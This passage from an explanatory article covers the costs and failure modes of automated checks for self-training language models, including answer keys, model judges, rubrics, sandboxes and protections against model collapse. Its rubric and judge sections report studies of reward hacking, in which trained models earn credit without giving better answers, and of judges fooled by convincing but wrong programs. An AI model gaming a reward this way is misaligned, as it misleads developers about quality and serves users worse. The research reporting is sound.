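Fixing the judge prevents it from drifting along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues took all the votes from the original model and stored the winning answers before training. This stabilised training and gave similar results to continually updating the votes. The stored answers keep the original model's errors, but the model can no longer earn a reward by giving the same answer to every question. In a related change, *CREAM* uses the consistency of rewards between rounds to restrain overconfident rankings.

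Shafayat and colleagues also trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems, as measured by how often the model's answers agreed. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data and roughly matched that from training on the whole collection with true answers. But selecting for agreement leaves out the questions the model is unsure about.

Early stopping keeps the gains from before the collapse, but it requires knowing when accuracy starts to fall. The model's own reward doesn't show this, because it keeps rising even as accuracy drops. Shafayat and colleagues found the right stopping point by checking the model against the true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170.

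## What do the checks cost, and where are none available?

A developer pays to generate and check every sample, including those the filter rejects. One kept example therefore costs

(cost of generating a sample + cost of checking it) / acceptance rate

In the Godot experiment from *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, the strict filter accepted 73 of the first 888 game projects, so each accepted project took about 12 generations and 12 runs of the game engine. Only 67 of them entered the training set, or one for about every 13 generations. With the lenient filter, each kept project took only one generation, but so few of those projects launched cleanly that getting a working one took as many generations as with the strict filter.

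If training works, the model needs fewer attempts to produce a project that passes the filter. In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the share of projects that passed the strict filter rose from 4.6% to 9.8% and then 17.5%, so the number of generations per accepted project fell from about 22 to 10 and then 6. With the larger 14B model, all three rounds took tens of hours on a single GPU.

Checking can also take far more model calls than generating. Lee and Liang had the model judge each of its own solutions with up to 20 calls. The cycle-consistency check takes two calls, the other two checks take one each, and the model repeats all three checks five times. With eight solutions per question, that makes up to 160 judge calls on top of the eight generation calls. If 45% of solutions pass, as in the previous section's example, each kept solution requires about 47 calls. If only one of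 the eight passes, it requires 168. For the 53,125 mathematics questions, the total could reach 8.9 million calls, though a program that stops at the first rejection would make fewer.

That is a lot of calls, but the developer makes them only once. Running the same checks at test time would take up to 168 calls for every question a user asks. Not counting the training run, the two approaches would have used the same number of calls after about 53,000 questions.

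Some judge calls are much slower than others. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) compared several judges on 93 answers that people had graded. Qwen3-8B took 1.09 seconds per verdict and agreed with the human grades 95% of the time. When it had to reason step by step, it took 15.78 seconds and agreed 88% of the time. Running 160 verdicts one after another would take three minutes at the faster speed and 42 minutes at the slower one. The difference in agreement comes from only six answers, but it suggests that spending more time on a verdict doesn't always make it more accurate.

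Even when checking answers takes almost no compute, generating them can take more than training. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), models had to decide whether a text supports a statement and quote the evidence. Generating candidate answers took 6.8 GPU-hours, and training on the selected ones took 2.9. The researchers had already reduced sampling by drawing one answer to each question and drawing more only if it was wrong. If a model gets 80% of questions right the first time and needs 32 more samples for each of the others, this method takes an average of 7.4 samples per question instead of 33. However, each easy question then contributes only the model's most probable answer, which may narrow the range of solutions.

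### Tree search and labels for single steps

Labeling steps from rollouts takes a lot of compute because each label needs many completions. *Accurate and Diverse LLM Mathematical Reasoning via Automated PRM-Guided GFlowNets* (2025) used 96 rollouts for every step it examined, starting from 70,000 problems. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a binary search that reduces the number of steps to examine. If the model can still reach the right answer from the middle of a solution, the first error probably comes later, so the program next tests the middle of the second half. At 96 rollouts per test, a 16-step solution then needs about four tests instead of 16, or 384 rollouts instead of 1,536. With one such solution per problem, 70,000 problems would still require about 27 million rollouts.

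Human labels cost more than labels from rollouts. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels of reasoning steps. If a labeller spends one minute on each step and earns $120 an hour, the top rate that recruiters advertise for software engineers, each label costs $2 and the full set costs about $1.6 million. At an assumed price of $0.50 per million tokens, 96 rollouts of 500 tokens each cost about 2.4 cents. But human labels avoid the rollout errors described earlier.

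Search can also reduce the computation needed for training. *DeepSearch* (2025) built tree search into reinforcement learning and reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on mathematical tests, using 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours than extended training.

### Software tasks

Checking a short function takes a few seconds of computation. A task in a real software project first needs an environment, which means a copy of the project with the right dependencies and a script that tests the solution. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 45,320 such environments from changes that programmers had submitted on GitHub. Language models set up each project and wrote the test script, adding new tests where the old ones didn't cover the problem. The tests had to fail on the original code and pass on the corrected code.

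Building the environments cost Fu and colleagues $891,000, or $19.66 each. Sampling attempts and selecting tasks of suitable difficulty cost another $576,000. They kept about 13,000 records of attempts from roughly 9,000 environments, so each record cost about $113. They discarded many environments because the tasks were trivial or unsolvable. In one trivial task, the problem description already named the file and the text to change.

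Environments can be much cheaper. *Change2Task* (2026) reports that 900 tasks cost $1,710, or $1.90 each, and took an average of 1.5 hours each to build. Model fees and automation made up 69% of the cost. Sharing a base environment among several tasks cut the total cost by only 11%, because it lowered the cost of computing and storage but roughly doubled the cost of automation. Sharing has a larger effect on disk space. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), one collection of about 2,400 tasks with separate images takes up 6 terabytes, while another fits 50,000 tasks into about 295 gigabytes by sharing images.

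Every attempt also needs a sandbox, an isolated machine where the model can run code. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) calculates that each sandbox costs about $0.10 an hour on rented servers and $0.20 to $0.84 on managed services, at September 2026 prices. If an attempt takes an hour and 5% of attempts pass, sandboxes alone add $2 to $17 to the cost of each kept example. Spare capacity that the provider can withdraw at any time is cheaper still. At the prices in *Orchard* (2026), running 128 smaller sandboxes for 240 hours would cost about $830 on spare capacity, compared with about $7,100 on one managed service.

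### Which tasks have a check

The price matters only where a check exists:

| Task | Check | Typical errors | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical answers | Answer key | Accepts right answers with wrong steps, rejects unusual formats | Under a second |
| Formal proofs | Proof checker | The formal statement may differ from the intended one | Seconds to hours, after formalisation |
| Code with tests | Running the tests | Accepts wrong programs that the tests don't catch | Usually seconds |
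| Long software tasks | Building the project and running its tests | Unstable tests, or tests that don't match the task | Minutes to hours |
| Factual questions | Reference answer or model judge | Outdated references, misconceptions that the judge shares | About 1 to 16 seconds for a model judge |
| Scientific claims | Experiment or expert review | Noise, poor design, persuasive but wrong arguments | Hours to years |
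| Essays and advice | Rubric, model judge or expert opinion | Favours length, coverage or a familiar style | Seconds for a model, often days for experts |

Even on tasks with the best checks, some errors go undetected. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that ends with the correct answer, 45, but includes the step 9 × 5 = 50. Comparing the final answer with an answer key misses this error. A program that recalculates every step catches it, but still can't check whether the method suits the problem.

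Proof checkers can now handle very long proofs. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line Lean proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found with the company's model Claude. They certified it one day after its release. But checking can begin only after someone has written the statement in a formal language. No one has done this for most of what people ask a language model, and it's hard to see how anyone could for a question like "Should I take this job?"

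Long software tasks take time to check, and some tests pass on one run and fail on the next. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) allows 30 minutes to build a project and 45 minutes to test it, and runs the tests three times. At those limits, a single check could take nearly three hours.

In science, the slow check is often the only reliable one. *Rehearse* (2026) deals with ideas for improving machine-learning models, where testing one idea takes a full training run. To reduce the number of runs, it has a model compare every pair among five ideas in both orders, which takes 20 calls, and then tests only the most promising, which still requires training. Model judges vary greatly in how well they assess reasoning. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) hid the final answers to multiple-choice questions in several subjects and asked judges whether the reasoning was right. Judges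 accepted right reasoning more often than wrong reasoning, by 9 to 67 percentage points depending on the judge and subject. If half the reasoning is right and a judge accepts 90% of that half, 53% of everything it accepts is right when the gap is 9 points, and 80% when the gap is 67 points.

### Rubrics

When no exact check exists, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular question. A model judges each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. A rubric score is easier to inspect than a single score for overall quality, but the model being trained can learn to meet the criteria without giving better answers.

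Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit and asked three frontier models whether the answers met them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

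With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

Using a good judge didn't solve the problem. In medicine, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training with the stronger judge raised completeness by 1.07 points on a scale from 1 to 7, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

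Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves were lopsided. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% concerned truth or things to avoid. Suppose a rubric has nine points to include and one error to avoid, all with equal weight. An answer that includes everything and makes the error scores 90%, while a correct answer that covers six of the points scores 70%. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, with only one training run per setting, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. A filter that keeps the highest-scoring answers would have the same problem, because it would favor the first answer over the second.

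Researchers have begun to work on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so a model can't reliably earn reward with a fixed template, but this can't add a criterion that no one thought to write. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives judges known biases to study when a model starts to exploit them and how to detect the exploitation.

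Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide, without an outside judge, when to stop training. They had the model write answers with the rubric, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. Under the weak judge, this gap stopped shrinking at about the time the scores from the frontier models stopped improving, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising.

### Judging by another model

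A judge from another model family shares fewer blind spots with the model in training, but it has its own. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained two models on factual questions with four judges. At the usual threshold, the trained models learned between 7 and 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions because the judge had rewarded them. A much stricter threshold reduced this to about one, but for every 100 new questions, the models then declined to give between 20 and 44 answers that they knew.

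A panel of judges would correct only some of a single judge's errors, because judges often make the same ones. When one judge rejected a right answer, most of the others also rejected it 61% to 88% of the time, compared with 16% to 36% of the time when the first judge accepted the right answer.

Choosing from more candidates does little to help if the judge has no reference answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had a judge pick the best of 16 programs without running them. The share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's verdicts and the test results grew from 20 to 59 points. The experiment involved no training, so selection alone was enough to find programs that looked right to the judge but failed the tests.

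For advice, asking a judge to compare two answers can take fewer judge calls than asking for separate scores. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) estimates that, for the traits it studied, separate scores need about seven judge calls per answer to reach a reliability of 0.8, and direct comparisons about 1.6. This doesn't hold for every criterion, since separate scores worked better for overall quality. Discarding situations also adds judge calls. Only 29% of the situations in that study produced a usable pair of a better and a worse answer, so each usable pair required judging about 3.4 situations.

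The order of the answers can also decide the result of a comparison. *Reels-RSI* (2026), on a system that improves its own explainer videos, found that its judge gave repeatable verdicts but favoured whichever video came second. The new version had come second in two of every three votes, which inflated its lead. The paper concludes that a model judge is a useful adviser but "a poor *oracle*". A judge may also favour models from its own company. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific requests, the judge gpt-5.6-sol ranked another model from the same company second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth.

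### Expert spot checks

Experts can't read every training example, but they can estimate how good a filter is from a random sample. If they check 100 accepted answers and find 90 right, the standard error is three percentage points. At 15 minutes per answer and $170 an hour, the rate recruiters advertise for physicists, this costs $4,250. A type of error that affects 5% of the accepted answers will almost certainly appear among the 100, and one that affects 1% has a 63% chance of appearing.

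The spot check removes few errors. If the training set has 10,000 answers and 10% are wrong, the experts find only about ten of the 1,000 errors. The check is useful when the developer acts on the results, for example by correcting a rubric or dropping a type of question on which the filter fails. The experts should also check some rejected answers, because they can't tell from accepted answers alone whether the filter discards everything unusual. Reference answers need checking too. In the study of speech models, the researchers examined cases where the judge's grades differed from the human grades and found two defective reference answers.

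### When a stronger judge becomes a teacher

A judge that only accepts or rejects writes nothing for the student to imitate, so by a strict definition it isn't an external teacher. Each verdict provides at most one bit of information, but 160,000 verdicts from a model with more medical knowledge than the student can still pass on a good deal of it.

The more the judge contributes beyond a yes or no, the more it resembles a teacher. A rubric that lists the facts a good answer should contain reveals much of the answer, and a judge that rewrites answers supplies text for the model to imitate. Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from a collection generated from reference answers, so the training drew on outside knowledge even before the judge gave a verdict.

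A frontier developer can test whether the method is useful to them by trying it with a judge no stronger than the student. If it fails, it depends on a stronger model, which such a developer doesn't have. A developer with a smaller model may not mind needing a stronger judge, but should compare the method with ordinary distillation, which might achieve more on the same budget.

### Keeping human data in every round

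Some protections work without checking individual samples. The best known is to keep human-written data in the training set. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models collapsed when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it accumulated alongside the original data.

Suppose a model estimates an average from n samples in each round, and the random error from n samples has variance v. If every round uses only new samples from the previous model, the total variance after k rounds is kv. If the samples accumulate, round k's new samples make up only 1/k of the data, so they add v/k² to the variance. The total after ten rounds is then 1.55v instead of 10v, and it never exceeds 1.65v.

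That total is still 65% more than the error after a single round on real data. An error can stop growing but remain larger than it would have been with real data alone. This may partly explain why, as *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes, some researchers report that mixing in real data prevents collapse while others report that collapse persists. The same paper notes that long-term stability may require fresh real data in every round.

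How much outside data is enough to avoid collapse depends on the model. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, show that a single outside data point may be enough for exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that in networks of models that learn from each other, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as all its sources ultimately depend on stable data. Neither result addresses whether the models' answers are true.

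*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) uses a detector of machine-written text to choose which examples to train on more often. This prevented collapse in two small language models. When trained on equal amounts of human and synthetic text, the models did better than with the human text alone. But a detector like this favours text that resembles human writing, which can still be false.

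*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the loss to ignore every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. In its experiments, real data made up a shrinking share of the training set, down to about 15% by the sixth stage. Models trained this way tolerated 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began, so the method delays collapse but does not rule it out.

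It doesn't favour correct tokens either. Suppose one token has a probability of 95% and another 5%. Training now ignores samples of the first and still learns from samples of the second, so on average it raises the rare token's probability, whether or not that token is correct.

### Stability is not correction

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, compared several of these protections directly. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers for five rounds. The researchers then tested it on 600 different multiple-choice questions. The last column shows how far its average confidence exceeded its accuracy, after an adjustment that removed the original model's overconfidence:

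| Training | Accuracy | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.3% | about 0 |
| Two passes over each round's answers | 56.7% | 4.9 |
| One pass | 56.9% | −1.7 |
| Ignoring tokens above 90% | 56.8% | −1.9 |
| A bonus for spread-out probabilities | 56.5% | 0.0 |
| Half the answers replaced by reference answers | 56.9% | −19.0 |

Most of the protections kept the model's confidence close to where it started, and none raised its accuracy. Reference answers left its confidence far too low. They might have helped more on questions like those in the training set, which the test didn't include.

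Plain self-training barely changed overall accuracy, but on the 20% of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. A developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed this drop.

Sumit and colleagues also traced most of the growing confidence to training twice on each sampled answer, and the rest to top-p truncation. With one pass and no truncation, the spread of the model's token probabilities stayed steady over the rounds, as the zero-gradient result predicts, although they ran that version only once.

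### Restarting, limiting rounds and penalising departure

Many of the methods described earlier restart from the original model in every round and train it on the newest samples. This keeps training noise from building up in the parameters. But the samples still come from the latest model, so training on them passes on its mistakes. In the simple model of drift, where each round fits the samples exactly, restarting would make no difference. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* combines restarting with a strict filter and the original reference projects, and its results don't show how much restarting contributed.

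Limiting the number of rounds is the simplest protection. The alternative is to draw more samples in each successive round, since *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that, without real data, the sample size must keep growing to prevent collapse. In the two-answer example, drawing ten samples every round leaves 35% of the original variety after ten rounds, on average. Starting with ten and doubling every round preserves about 81% however long training continues, but the tenth round alone needs 5,120 samples per question. Stopping after two rounds of ten samples also preserves 81%, with only 20 samples per question in total. Neither approach removes the model's initial errors, and a single round at a low temperature can entrench them.

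A penalty for moving away from the original model limits the damage even over many rounds. Let q be the distribution of the training samples and p₀ that of the original model. If the loss is KL(q‖p) + λ·KL(p₀‖p), the best new model is

p = (q + λp₀) / (1 + λ)

With sampling at T = 0.5 and λ = 1, a wrong answer that starts at a probability of 70% rises to 77% after one round with the penalty and settles at about 83%. Without the penalty, its probability approaches 100%.

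The same penalty also limits improvement. Even if a perfect filter removed every wrong answer from the samples, the wrong answer's probability would fall only to 35% and stay there. Because the penalty limits corrections as well as mistakes, a developer with a reliable filter should weaken the penalty, while a developer without one can at best prevent the model's existing errors from getting worse.
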